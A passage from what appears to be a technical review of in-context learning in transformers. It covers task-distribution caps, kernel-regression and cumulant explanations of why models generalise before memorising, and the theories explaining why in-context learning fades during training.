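| Small neural network | each layer's weights separately | 135° |

The small networks had three inputs and three hidden units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The 60° figure is hard to compare with the others. When all twelve weights come from one sphere, the pole that Goddard and colleagues chose is a network whose output weights are zero. Networks near either pole therefore output values close to zero and are easy to predict. The error rises and then falls as the test tasks move away from the pole, and the 60° figure covers only test angles below 90°. Drawing each layer's weights from its own sphere removes this problem, and the transition then comes at 135°, as it does for the labels.

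Given these results, the transition is unlikely to be specific to linear regression. The angle at which it occurs changes with the noise and the kind of task.

### What linear attention would do with the same caps

Even the narrowest cap spans the whole space, so a linear attention layer trained on any of these caps could solve every task on the sphere if its prompts were long enough. With 50 examples in the prompt, the gains depend on how widely the training tasks are spread.

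The values in the table below come from the gain formula, not from an experiment. They assume 10 dimensions, 50 examples, no noise and tasks spread uniformly over the cap. If $\vartheta$ is a task's angle from the pole, the training variance along the axis is the average of $\cos^2\vartheta$, and the variance in each of the nine directions perpendicular to it is the average of $\sin^2\vartheta/9$.

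| Half-angle of the cap | Gain along the axis | Gain across the axis | Length of the average task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| 45° | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 90° | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| 120° | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| 180° | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |

The rows for 90° and 180° have the same gains because a task $w$ and its opposite $-w$ have the same $ww^\top$ and so contribute equally to the second moments. A half-sphere contains one task from each opposite pair, so it gives the layer the same second moments as the full sphere. The gain in both cases is $n/(n+d+1)=50/61$. Turnbull and Simon obtain the same factor for kernel methods that have learned the main part of the general rule. The gains at 120° are slightly unbalanced because that cap leaves out only the tasks around one pole.

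On this calculation, linear attention treats all directions equally once the training cap reaches 90°, while the transformer needs a cap of about 120°. The difference is clearer for narrow caps. Flipping the sign of every output in a prompt also flips the sign of the layer's estimate $\Gamma c$, so its error is the same at $-v$ as at $v$. After training on a 15° cap, the layer would have an error of 0.05 at both poles and 0.62 on tasks at right angles to them. The transformer trained on that cap failed at the opposite pole, so it had learned a rule that distinguishes $v$ from $-v$, which linear attention cannot do.

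Comparing the half-sphere with the full sphere narrows down what such a rule can depend on. The two have the same even moments, so the average product of any two, four or six task components is the same on both. Only the odd moments differ, starting with the average task, which has length 0.26 on the half-sphere and zero on the full sphere. If a model solves the whole sphere after training on all of it, but not after training on half, what it learns must depend on these odd moments.

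Linear attention itself can specialise if it keeps the weights that multiply the query by the prompt's average squared output. For noise-free tasks of length one, that average is close to 1, so these weights add a nearly constant vector to the estimate. Repeating the calculation with these weights predicts that a layer trained on the 15° cap would estimate a component of $+0.89$ along $v$ when the true value is $-1$. A layer trained on a half-sphere would reproduce 0.72 of the task at the pole but only 0.55 at the opposite pole. For a 120° cap, the figures are 0.80 and 0.78.

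The bias towards the pole has thus almost disappeared at the angle where the transformers change their behaviour. But it fades smoothly, so it does not explain a sharp transition. The calculation also falls far short of the transformers' accuracy, since a single linear layer would have an error of about 0.18 even after training on the full sphere. A deep nonlinear network can learn much more complex specialised rules, such as finding the task in the cap that best fits the examples. A plausible explanation is that a half-sphere already contains the information needed for the general rule, but the transformer does not learn it because a specialised rule gives a lower training loss. As the cap widens, specialising reduces the loss by less, until eventually training no longer leads to a specialised rule.

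This reading may also explain why the GPT-2 model of Kwon and colleagues behaved as the span theory predicts. Their training tasks came from Gaussians centred on zero, so each task was as likely as its opposite and the average task was uninformative. Training on two opposite caps at once would test this reading directly. Two opposite 15° caps have the same second moments as one, but their average task is zero. If transformers specialise because of the average task, a model trained on both caps should handle tasks between them much better than a model trained on one. If the model instead learns to pick the closest task from either cap, it should still fail on those tasks.

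### Later theoretical work

Kwon and colleagues write that defining task diversity by the size of a cap made the problem intractable for theory, which is one reason they use subspaces. Their explanation, based on the span of the training tasks, can only partly account for the results with caps. All twelve caps span the whole task space, yet some models trained on them failed on most of it. The span does account for the failure in a study by Hill and colleagues, mentioned by Goddard and colleagues, in which transformers failed on tasks orthogonal to all the training tasks.

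Letey and colleagues cite the cap experiments as a notable exception in a literature that mostly draws training and test tasks from the same distribution. Their own error formula assumes that the training tasks average to zero, so it omits the nonzero average that distinguishes a half-sphere from a full sphere. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) treats the span theory and the cap experiments as complementary, and bounds the error when test tasks come from a different distribution than the training tasks. None of these works derives or disputes a transition at 120°.

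## Why a general rule can be learned on the way to memorisation

The transformers that solved unseen tasks had missed the optimum for their own training distribution, whether their training tasks came from a finite list or from one region of the task space. In November 2026, Turnbull and Simon asked why missing that optimum should lead to something as useful as ridge regression. They argued that models learn the simple parts of the memorising solution before the complicated parts, and that the simple parts alone come close to the generalising solution, so a model generalises when it is partway to memorising.

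They derive the argument for kernel regression, a method for which researchers can calculate the order of learning.

### What kernel regression learns first

Kernel regression makes predictions from similarities. A kernel $K(z,z')$ is a function that gives a large number for similar prompts and a small one for dissimilar prompts. The prediction for a new prompt $z$ is a weighted sum over the $N$ training prompts,

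$$\hat f(z)=\sum_{m=1}^{N} a_m K(z,z^{(m)}),$$

with the weights $a_m$ chosen to fit the training outputs. Each $z$ is a whole prompt, written as one long vector.

The neural tangent kernel from the section on gradient descent is a kernel of this sort. If it stays fixed during training, as it does in very wide networks that are suitably set up, the network learns like kernel regression. The network then only reweights the features it had at the start, so it does no feature learning.

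Some functions are easier for a given kernel than others. Suppose we average a function over all training prompts, weighted by their similarity to $z$. For most functions this changes the shape, but for an eigenfunction $\phi$ it changes only the size:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z'}\big[K(z,z')\,\phi(z')\big]=\lambda\,\phi(z).$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda$ is large for smooth eigenfunctions, which have similar values on similar prompts. It is small for eigenfunctions that fluctuate quickly, because the fluctuations cancel in the average. Any target function is a weighted sum of these eigenfunctions.

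Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, describe learning as a competition between eigenfunctions for a limited supply. With no penalty on large weights, kernel regression on $N$ samples reproduces on average a fraction

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}\qquad\text{of eigenfunction } i,\quad\text{where } \kappa \text{ solves}\quad \sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}=N.$$

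These fractions provably always add up to the number of samples. The formula for each one is an approximation, but it agrees well with experiments.

For example, a kernel might have ten eigenfunctions with eigenvalue 1 and a thousand with eigenvalue 0.001. With 5 samples, it learns 43% of each of the ten and less than 0.1% of each of the thousand. With 100 samples, it learns 99% of each of the ten but only 9% of each of the thousand.

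For many kernels, the easy functions are low-degree polynomials. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*. For a single normally distributed input with variance 1 and the kernel $\exp(-(z-z')^2/18)$, a Gaussian of width 3, each extra power of $zz'$ in the kernel's expansion brings another factor of about $1/9$. The eigenvalues for degrees 0, 1, 2 and 3 are therefore roughly 1, $1/9$, $1/81$ and $1/729$. This ordering breaks down if the kernel is too narrow compared with the spread of the data.

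### The memorising solution, degree by degree

Kernel regression trained on prompts from $M$ tasks approaches the memorising solution as the number of prompts grows, because that solution is the average output given the prompt. Turnbull and Simon split the memorising solution into eigenfunctions to find out what kernel regression learns before it reaches that solution.

The exponentials in its formula make this look difficult, but they drop out. The size of each component is

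$$v_i=\mathbb{E}\big[f_{\text{mem}}(z)\,\phi_i(z)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[y_{\text{query}}\,\phi_i(z)\big],$$

so we can replace the memorising solution by the actual output of the query.

Suppose each task is a single number $w$ and the inputs are standard normal. For a given task, each product $y_ix_i$ averages $w$, and so does $y_{\text{query}}x_{\text{query}}$. The product of $y_{\text{query}}$ and the polynomial $(y_1x_1)\cdots(y_kx_k)\,x_{\text{query}}$ therefore averages $w^{k+1}$ for that task. Its average over all training prompts is the average of $w^{k+1}$ over the training tasks. The polynomial has degree $2k+1$ because each of the $k$ examples contributes an input and an output, and the query contributes its input.

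| Degree | Typical term | Statistic of the training tasks | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_{\text{query}}$ | mean | uses the average training task |
| 3 | $y_ix_i\,x_{\text{query}}$ | covariance | estimates the task from the examples |
| 5 | $y_ix_i\,y_jx_j\,x_{\text{query}}$ | third order (skewness) | starts to favour particular training tasks |
| 7 | $y_ix_i\,y_jx_j\,y_kx_k\,x_{\text{query}}$ | fourth order (kurtosis) | favours them more sharply |

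Even degrees are missing because reversing the sign of every number in a prompt also reverses the sign of the prediction.

The eigenfunctions of each degree contain only what lower degrees leave over. The statistics that matter are therefore cumulants, which remove from each average of powers whatever the lower-order statistics already determine. One obtains the cumulants by taking derivatives, at $t=0$, of

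$$\log\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tw}\big].$$

For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $s$, this function is $\mu t+\tfrac12 st^2$. Its third and higher derivatives are zero, so all of a Gaussian's cumulants beyond the mean and variance are zero. For two equally likely tasks, $+1$ and $-1$, the function is $\log\cosh t=\tfrac12t^2-\tfrac1{12}t^4+\dots$, which gives a fourth cumulant of $-2$.

For these two tasks, the memorising estimate is $\tanh(S/\sigma^2)$, where $S=\sum_i y_ix_i$, so it always lies between $-1$ and $1$. With 10 examples and a noise variance of 0.25, its degree-three part is $0.82\,c$, where $c=S/n$ is the rough estimate of the task from the earlier sections. If the prompt comes from the unseen task $w=3$, the memorising solution estimates 1, the degree-three part estimates 2.45 on average, and ridge regression estimates about 2.9. The degree-three part is therefore much closer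 to the correct value than the full memorising solution it comes from.

This part is the best cubic fit on the training prompts, not the start of the function's Taylor series, which begins with $40\,c$. Turnbull and Simon warn that cutting off such a series after any finite number of terms gives the wrong coefficients.

### How close the degree-three part comes to ridge regression

In $d$ dimensions, when the training tasks have mean $\mu$ and vary equally in every direction, the estimate after learning degree three is approximately

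$$\hat w_3=\mu+\frac{n}{n+d+1}\,(c-\mu).$$

(This omits a small noise correction.) When $\mu=0$, the fraction equals the gain of a linear attention layer. The two also agree when tasks are unevenly spread, provided they average to zero and have no skewness. Kernel regression that has learned only degree three therefore behaves like the best linear attention layer, but unlike that layer, it can go on to memorise.

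To reach this point, kernel regression has to learn to ignore many quadratic functions of the prompt. Turnbull and Simon estimate that about $n^2d^2/2$ of these functions have larger eigenvalues than the degree-three terms it needs. They use up samples even though the target has no component along them, so the number of training prompts required is also about $n^2d^2/2$.

| Dimension $d$ | Context length $n$ | Prompts needed, $n^2d^2/2$ | Fraction captured at degree three | Further fraction from degree five |
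|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | about 610 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 96 | about 41,000 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The last column concerns a degree-five term that contains only one output. It belongs to the general rule, because it corrects for the uneven spread of the inputs within a particular prompt. Kernel regression can gain from it without memorising only if the training tasks have no skewness, since the first memorising terms otherwise arrive at the same degree. The extra fraction is

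$$\frac{n(d+1)}{(n+d+1)(n+d+3)}.$$

Ridge regression is thus only approximately a polynomial of degree three, and the approximation is poor when prompts are short. A second result of Turnbull and Simon's is exact. Replace the list of training tasks in the memorising solution by a Gaussian with the same mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$, which removes all the higher cumulants. The estimate becomes

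$$\big(X^\top X+\sigma^2\hat\Sigma^{-1}\big)^{-1}\big(X^\top\mathbf y+\sigma^2\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\mu\big).$$

This is ridge regression adjusted to the mean and covariance of the training tasks. In directions that no training task covers, it ignores the examples and returns the mean, so it is still limited by the span of the training tasks.

### Three phases in kernels and random-feature networks

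If the argument is right, the model should go through three phases as the number of training prompts grows. It should first predict with the average training task, then generalise, and finally memorise. Its error should fall throughout on training tasks, but fall and then rise on new ones.

Turnbull and Simon tested this with kernel regression on 16 tasks in 5 dimensions, with 7 examples per prompt. The measured errors closely matched the predicted curves. However, exact kernel regression compares every pair of training prompts, which limited the tests to about 50,000 prompts, far too few to reach the predicted third phase.

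Two design choices also made the problem easier in this experiment. Turnbull and Simon adjusted the inputs in every prompt to make $X^\top X$ an exact multiple of the identity matrix. Ridge regression is then a polynomial of degree three, so the 54% limit for $d=5$ and $n=7$ does not apply. They also designed the kernel for this problem, making it linear in the query and removing the even-degree functions. This excludes the quadratic functions behind the estimate of $n^2d^2/2$.

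To reach memorisation, they used random-feature networks, which have two layers. The first keeps its random initial weights and only the second is trained, so these networks don't learn features either. One set was trained on 8 tasks in 4 dimensions, with 5 examples per prompt and about 3.4 billion prompts in total. Their error on new tasks fell below that of the memorising solution after $10^5$ to $10^6$ prompts and was lowest once the network had learned the main degree-three term. After about $10^7$ prompts, the error rose again as the network learned degree-five terms. The third phase can therefore occur without feature learning.

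The formula $n^2d^2/2$ indicates how the number of prompts needed grows, but not how many are needed. It gives only 200 for this case. Stochastic gradient descent is slower than exact kernel regression because the largest eigenvalue limits the step size, so functions with small eigenvalues need many steps. But even when Turnbull and Simon solved a similar network exactly, with $d=n=4$, it needed about 4,000 prompts to beat the memorising solution on new tasks, and its error stayed well above that of ridge regression.

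In another experiment, a random-feature network learned to generalise from just four tasks in three dimensions. Turnbull and Simon chose tasks with mean zero and exactly equal variance in every direction. Four such tasks must lie at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, for instance

$$(1,1,1),\quad(1,-1,-1),\quad(-1,1,-1),\quad(-1,-1,1).$$

With 96 examples per prompt, the degree-three part reproduces 96% of any task in the space. In Turnbull and Simon's only run of this experiment, the network began to learn the degree-three part after about $10^6$ prompts and handled new tasks almost perfectly. It showed no sign of memorising when training ended at close to $10^9$ prompts, though they expect it to memorise eventually.

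### Spread, shape and number of tasks

Turnbull and Simon conclude from these results that generalisation depends on how Gaussian the training tasks are, not on how many there are. They also count an even spread of tasks as a condition, but it affects a different phase. It improves the general rule that the model learns at degree three, whereas a Gaussian shape removes the terms that later draw the model towards memorising.

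The four corners of the tetrahedron are spread perfectly evenly but are far from Gaussian. The product of the three coordinates is 1 at every corner, but averages zero for a Gaussian. That experiment therefore shows the value of an even spread. The network avoided memorising because it had not yet reached degree five.

Tasks drawn at random vary more in some directions than in others, even if their distribution is the same in every direction. Letey and colleagues first described this effect for in-context learning. The table uses the standard large-dimension formula for the variances of a random sample, which is only approximate in 8 dimensions. Prompts have 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.25.

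| Random training tasks | Training variance, weakest to strongest direction | Degree-three gain, weakest to strongest | Gain of the adjusted ridge regression, weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.09 to 2.91 | 0.14 to 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 0.42 to 1.83 | 0.44 to 0.74 | 0.96 |
| 1,024 | 0.83 to 1.18 | 0.59 to 0.67 | 0.98 |

The last column is the gain of the exact Gaussian version above, for a prompt with evenly spread inputs. Weak coverage barely lowers this gain, because even a small training variance along a direction lets the predictor account for a possible component there, and 16 examples are enough to measure it. The degree-three rule applies a fixed gain to every prompt and cannot make this adjustment. With 16 training tasks, it reproduces only about a seventh of a new task's component along the weakest direction.

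Uneven inputs have the same effect as uneven tasks. Suppose one input coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1. Multiplying that coordinate by 10 gives it a variance of 1, and dividing the task's component along it by 10 keeps the outputs the same. The variance of that component across the training tasks then falls to a hundredth of its original value.

The number of tasks, $M$, still matters. For random tasks, the entries of the unwanted cumulants shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt M$, so going from 256 to 16,384 tasks makes them eight times smaller. This gives a reason for the threshold that Raventós and colleagues observed.

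The number of tasks also limits how closely they can match a Gaussian. Matching a Gaussian's mean and covariance in $d$ dimensions takes at least $d+1$ tasks, and matching its statistics up to fourth order takes at least $(d+1)(d+2)/2$, which is 45 in 8 dimensions. With fewer than 45 tasks in 8 dimensions, some quadratic function is zero at every task. Its square has degree four and averages zero over the tasks but more than zero over a Gaussian, so the statistics up to fourth order cannot all match.

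Turnbull and Simon also varied the number of random tasks from 1 to 1,024, in 8 dimensions with 15 examples per prompt. The random-feature network followed the memorising solution up to 4 tasks and then moved towards ridge regression until about 64. They describe this as reproducing, without feature learning, the effect of task diversity that Raventós and colleagues found.

The curves look similar but probably have different causes. Turnbull and Simon stopped training soon after their networks had learned degree three, and estimate that degree five would have taken at least a hundred times as many prompts. The networks had no opportunity to memorise, so the improvement with more tasks must come from better estimates of the mean and a more even spread. Raventós and colleagues' transformer, with the same dimension and noise variance, still memorised at 64 tasks.

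### What the transformer experiment establishes

Turnbull and Simon directly tested the role of the higher cumulants in transformers that can memorise. They trained GPT-2-style models with 12 layers and a width of 256 on 256 tasks in 8 dimensions, with 16 examples per prompt. Training took 300,000 steps of 64 prompts, or about 75,000 prompts per task. All the task sets had mean zero and exactly equal variance in every direction, so they differed only in their higher cumulants.

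| Task set | Third-order cumulants | Size of fourth-order cumulants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Gaussian draws | about 1.6 | 5.2 to 5.7 | generalises, then memorises |
| Symmetric, fourth order reduced | zero | 2.4 | generalises for longer |
| Symmetric, fourth order removed | zero | below 0.002 | still generalises at the end |

In the symmetric sets, every task $w$ is paired with its opposite $-w$, so all odd cumulants are zero. The first memorising term then appears at degree seven and depends on the fourth cumulant. Turnbull and Simon chose the tasks by numerical optimisation to shrink or remove this cumulant.

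All the models first approached ridge regression on new tasks, but some stayed close to it longer. The number of training tasks cannot explain the difference, since every model had 256. Nor can a less harmful form of memorisation, since the memorising solutions for the different task sets have similar errors on new tasks. This is good evidence that transformers use the higher-order statistics of their tasks to memorise.

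The evidence for the role of the fourth cumulant in particular comes from comparing the two symmetric sets, because the random set also differs from them in skewness. The optimisation also reduced the sixth-order cumulants in both symmetric sets, which may partly explain the last model's stability. The theory implies that this model would eventually memorise too, since no finite set of tasks is exactly Gaussian, and the experiment does not rule this out.

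The experiment also leaves open whether transformers learn polynomials in order of degree. At $d=8$ and $n=16$, the degree-three part captures only 64% of the general rule, and the helpful degree-five term raises this to 85%. Raventós and colleagues found that transformers trained on enough tasks come much closer to ridge regression than that. They must therefore learn many higher-degree terms of the general rule before the memorising terms of similar degree. Turnbull and Simon conjecture that feature learning causes the helpful degree-five term to be learned earlier when the tasks have little skewness. For transformers, cumulants explain the order of learning better than degree does. Transformers first use the mean and covariance of the tasks, through whatever function does this well, and use the finer structure later.

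### How far the argument reaches

The calculations assume Gaussian inputs and linear tasks. Turnbull and Simon have not proved their approximation for the eigenfunctions, although it matched numerical results for four kernels in 4 dimensions. The approximation assumes that the eigenvalues fall quickly with degree. The formula that turns eigenvalues into errors is also approximate, and they found that it fails when the tasks have only one dimension.

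Other work supports the idea that networks learn simple statistics first. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer networks that do learn features, and these learned polynomials in the order of the kernel's eigenvalues, though the training time grew only as $1/\sqrt\lambda$. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reports an even closer parallel, in which networks early in training performed well on artificial data that shared only the low-order statistics of their training set, then lost this ability later. Transformers trained on natural language learn interactions between more and more words or word pieces as training proceeds, according to *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024).

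Similar results exist for models that generate images. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) finds that these models learn pairwise statistics before higher-order ones. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), models start producing good new images earlier in training than they start reproducing their training images.

None of these studies measures the cumulants of a set of tasks, but they make the order of learning plausible outside regression. Whether the low-order part of a memorising solution is a useful general rule depends on the problem. In linear regression it is, because a Gaussian prior leads to ridge regression. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a similar sequence for a simple model of documents about different topics, where the in-context solution appears first if the tasks are diverse enough, and a specialised one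 later replaces it.

### Fixed features and learned features

Turnbull and Simon claim that in-context learning does not need feature learning, and their results with random-feature networks support this for linear regression. Attention is not essential either. In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024), plain networks without attention reached nearly the same error as ridge regression, given enough computation. But those networks could learn features, and they received new tasks throughout training, so they had no fixed set of tasks to memorise.

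What feature learning contributes is efficiency. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (October 2026) measures this for nonlinear targets of the form

$$y=\sigma_\star\!\Big(\frac{a\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\Big)+\text{noise},$$

where the vector $a$ changes from task to task and the function $\sigma_\star$ stays the same. Its kernel learner turns each input into a fixed list of polynomial features and then applies linear attention. Its feature learner applies linear attention to the raw inputs and then learns a function to apply to the result. Unlike Turnbull and Simon's method, this kernel learner does not compare whole prompts.

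In the main experiment, the inputs had 32 dimensions and the target had a linear and a quadratic part. The kernel learner had 559 features per input, so its attention matrix had about 312,000 entries, compared with 1,024 for the feature learner. Both trained on 24 tasks with 1,024 examples per prompt.

| Training prompts | Learner | Error on training tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
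| 36,864 | feature | 0.061 | 0.421 |
| 36,864 | kernel | 0.088 | 0.675 |
| 1,200,000 | feature | 0.046 | 0.354 |
| 1,200,000 | kernel | 0.037 | 0.657 |

With plenty of data, the kernel learner was more accurate than the feature learner on the training tasks but much worse on unseen ones. This is probably because the 24 training tasks cover 24 of the 32 directions that matter to the feature learner but at most 24 of the 559 that matter to the kernel learner. More data does not add the missing directions, and even with unlimited prompts the calculated errors are 0.36 for the feature learner and 0.67 for the kernel learner.

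Fixed features also require longer prompts. With unlimited training tasks and prompts and no noise, the kernel learner reproduces a fraction

$$\frac{c_k^2\,n}{D_k+c_k^2\,n}$$

of the target's degree-$k$ part, where $c_k^2$ is that part's share of the output variance and $D_k$ is the number of features of degree $k$. In the experiment's setting, the linear part has a share of 0.75 and 32 features, and the quadratic part has a share of 0.25 and 527 features. With 64 examples, the kernel learner would reproduce 60% of the linear part but only 3% of the quadratic part. With 1,024 examples, the figures are 96% and 33%. In general, it needs a context length of order $d^k$ for a part of degree $k$. The feature learner needs a context length of order $d$ for all parts together, because it only has to find the direction $a$ and has already learned the function $\sigma_\star$.

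Neither learner can express the memorising solution, so the comparison does not test whether feature learning makes a model memorise sooner or later. It does show that relying on fixed features, which Turnbull and Simon concluded are sufficient, can become very inefficient once the tasks are nonlinear. However, the feature learner fits its final function to the context length used in training, and its error can rise when test prompts are much longer, whereas the kernel learner's error keeps falling.

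## Why the general rule lasts in some training runs and fades in others

A transformer that has learned to solve unseen tasks can lose this ability if training continues. Its error on the training tasks keeps falling, so the training loss alone does not show the change. Researchers call this transience. Aaditya Singh and colleagues first described it in 2023 for a classification task, and Panwar and colleagues found it in linear regression a year later.

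In the two-layer regression transformers of Carroll and colleagues, the pattern depended on the number of training tasks.

| Training tasks | Error on unseen tasks as training proceeds |
|---|---|
| 6 or 8 | dips slightly, then rises |
| 16 to 128 | falls towards that of ridge regression, then rises to that of the memorising solution |
| 182 or 256 | falls, then rises part of the way |
| 362 or more | ends close to that of ridge regression |

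The detour also affects how the models handle their training tasks. Carroll and colleagues included one task in every training set and compared all the models on 512 prompts from it. They summarised the outputs with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. As the number of tasks grew towards the threshold, the models' outputs moved further towards those of ridge regression before approaching the memorising solution. The two components they plotted capture only 27.5% of the variation, so the plot is an incomplete picture.

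The order of learning described in the previous section is one explanation for why a general rule comes first. Other researchers explain why the rule later fades by the speed of learning, by parts that both solutions share, or by a balance between accuracy and simplicity. These explanations differ on whether the general rule can last indefinitely.

### A race between two ways of answering

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, attribute the threshold to how fast the network memorises. They gave each of $M$ random items a fixed label, $+1$ or $-1$. Each prompt listed 100 labelled items and then repeated one of them without its label. A network can store all $M$ labels in its weights, or it can learn the general rule of finding the copy in the prompt and reading off its label, which also works for new items. A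 one-layer transformer stored the labels when $M$ was below about 10,000 and learned the general rule when $M$ was larger.

In their simplified model, an attention part looks up the label in the prompt, a feedforward network recalls stored labels, and the model adds the two scores. The attention part has only two adjustable numbers. The first, $\beta$, controls how strongly the query attends to its copy, and the second, $w$, controls how much the label found there counts. Early in training they follow

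$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{c(t)}{n}\big(e^{\beta}-c_2w\big),\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}=\frac{c(t)}{n}\,w\,e^{\beta},$$

where $n$ is the context length and $c_2$ lies between 0 and 1. The factor $c(t)$ is the average probability that the feedforward network alone still gives to the wrong label. It starts near one half and falls to zero as the network memorises. Memorising thus slows down the learning of the general rule, and if it finishes first, the general rule never forms.

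If the feedforward network could not memorise at all, the general rule would take a time of about $n\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{-\beta_0}$ to form, where $\beta_0$ is the starting value of $\beta$. Long prompts slow it down because the copy is only one of $n$ items. Nguyen and Reddy define the time needed to memorise as $T_M=2\int_0^\infty c(t)\,dt$. In separate experiments with feedforward networks, they measured

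$$T_M\propto M^{0.7}.$$

The general rule forms if forming it takes less time than $T_M$. The threshold should therefore grow with context length $n$ as $n^{1/0.7}=n^{1.43}$. In the trained transformers the exponent was 1.41, so doubling the context length raises the threshold by a factor of about 2.7.

Capacity did not set this threshold, because $T_M$ remained finite up to 50,000 items, far beyond the 10,000 at which the behaviour changed. Chance mattered close to the threshold. In about 250 runs with 9,666 items, the general rule either formed early or never formed, because small differences in $\beta_0$ have an exponential effect on how long the rule takes to form.

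Losing the rule again requires something more. Once it has formed, few errors remain for the feedforward network to learn from, so memorising continues extremely slowly. In the simplified model, the general rule then lasts unless a penalty of strength $\lambda$ pushes $w$ towards zero. With the penalty, $w$ follows

$$w\,e^{w}=\frac{C(t)}{\lambda},$$

where $C(t)$ starts near 1 and falls towards zero as the network memorises. For $\lambda=0.001$, $w$ is 5.2 when $C=1$ but only 0.57 when $C=0.001$. The stored labels by then suffice for the training items, and the penalty removes the attention part that has become unnecessary. The full one-layer transformer also lost the general rule when Nguyen and Reddy penalised its attention weights more heavily than the rest.

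In the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, by contrast, weight decay lowered the number of tasks needed to generalise. They applied it to the whole network, so it also acted on the weights that would store the tasks. The race model assumes that attention and the feedforward network have clearly separate roles, which suits this classification task but need not hold in a deep regression transformer.

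### When both solutions use the same parts

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined a case where the two solutions are not separate. They trained a two-layer transformer without feedforward layers on images of 12,800 different handwritten characters, each with a fixed label. Each prompt showed two labelled images, then a query image showing the same character as one of them.

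Researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt to find out which method the model used. A model that uses the labels in the prompt gives the swapped label, while one that relies on its training gives the original. The transformer gave the swapped labels at first but reverted to the original ones later in training.

Even at the end, however, the model was searching the prompt for the label that the query's character had carried in training, and then copying it. It did barely better than guessing when that label was missing from the prompt, but when the label stood next to the wrong image, the model was 98.7% accurate at choosing between the two labels shown.

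The second layer works in nearly the same way in both phases, finding a matching position and copying its label, but the first layer changes. At first, each label position collects information about the image before it, so the second layer can match the query with that image. Later, each label position attends to itself, and the second layer matches the query with the label. When Singh and colleagues put the final second-layer weights into earlier versions of the network, their behaviour barely changed, except in versions from the very start of training.

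This sharing helps the general rule to form. A new network made little progress for a long time on data that only the general rule could solve, but it learned quickly when it started with second-layer weights from a finished run. Second-layer weights from a run on data that only the final method could solve also helped, if they were taken after roughly 10 to 32 million training sequences. Later weights did not help, apparently because the layer had become too specialised.

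A small mathematical model reproduces this course of events. In condensed form, its loss is

$$\big(L_{\text{gen}}+\mu\big)\,L_{\text{mem}}+\alpha\,\lVert a\rVert^2\lVert d\rVert^2.$$

The vector $a$ represents the first layer's role in the general rule, and $d$ its role in the final method. $L_{\text{gen}}$ measures the error in the parts needed for the general rule, and $L_{\text{mem}}$ the error in those needed for the final method. Both losses contain the same two vectors, which represent the shared second layer. The last term penalises having $a$ and $d$ at the same time. In the simulation, $a$ is learned faster because it has only 20 components, while $d$ has 160. But if $\mu$ is positive, the loss can reach zero only through the final method, and $a$ eventually shrinks. With $\mu=0$, both methods are equally good in the end, and the general rule lasts because it is learned faster.

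Singh and colleagues tested this on the transformer by making the general rule easier to apply. Applying it normally requires matching two different drawings of the same character. When they put an exact copy of the query image in the prompt, the general rule persisted. With exact copies, it also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer with feedforward layers, although that larger model had not completely lost the rule by the end of its ordinary run either.

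This remedy has no exact counterpart in linear regression with a finite list of tasks, because the memorising solution always has a lower training loss than ridge regression. Transience can also occur without competing circuits, as Turnbull and Simon observed in random-feature networks, whose fixed first layer rules out such circuits.

### Weighing accuracy against complexity

Carroll and colleagues look for a principle that does not depend on the particular circuits. They borrow it from Bayesian statistics, which assigns probabilities to possible weight settings and updates them as data arrive. A region of weight space can have a high probability because its weights fit the data well, or because it contains many settings that fit almost equally well. With $N$ training samples, the region around a solution $u$ has a cost of approximately

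$$N\,\ell(u)+\lambda(u)\ln N,$$

and a lower cost means a higher probability. Here $\ell(u)$ is the loss and $\lambda(u)$ is the local learning coefficient, which measures complexity.

The coefficient describes how precisely the weights must be set. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the loss at $u$. For small $\varepsilon$, and leaving out logarithmic factors,

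$$V(\varepsilon)\propto\varepsilon^{\lambda}.$$

If the loss near the solution is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the weight settings with loss below $\varepsilon$ form a disc with area proportional to $\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. If the loss is $w_1^2$, they form a strip with width proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1/2$. The second weight can then take any value and adds no complexity. In both cases, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights that affect the loss.

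The loss term grows in proportion to $N$, whereas the complexity term grows only with $\log N$. A simpler but less accurate solution can therefore have the lower sum of the two terms at first and the higher sum later. Suppose ridge regression has a loss 0.01 higher than the memorising solution and a complexity coefficient 50 lower. Its sum is then lower up to about 55,000 samples. If the difference in loss is only 0.001, the switch comes at about 670,000 samples. More training tasks bring the two losses closer together and make memorising more complex, and both effects postpone the switch.

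Carroll and colleagues checked these trends in trained models. To estimate the coefficient, they moved a model's weights randomly around their final values, favouring settings with low loss, and measured how much the loss rose on average. The estimate for models that memorised increased with the number of tasks, and passed the value for ridge-like models at about the number of tasks where transience began.

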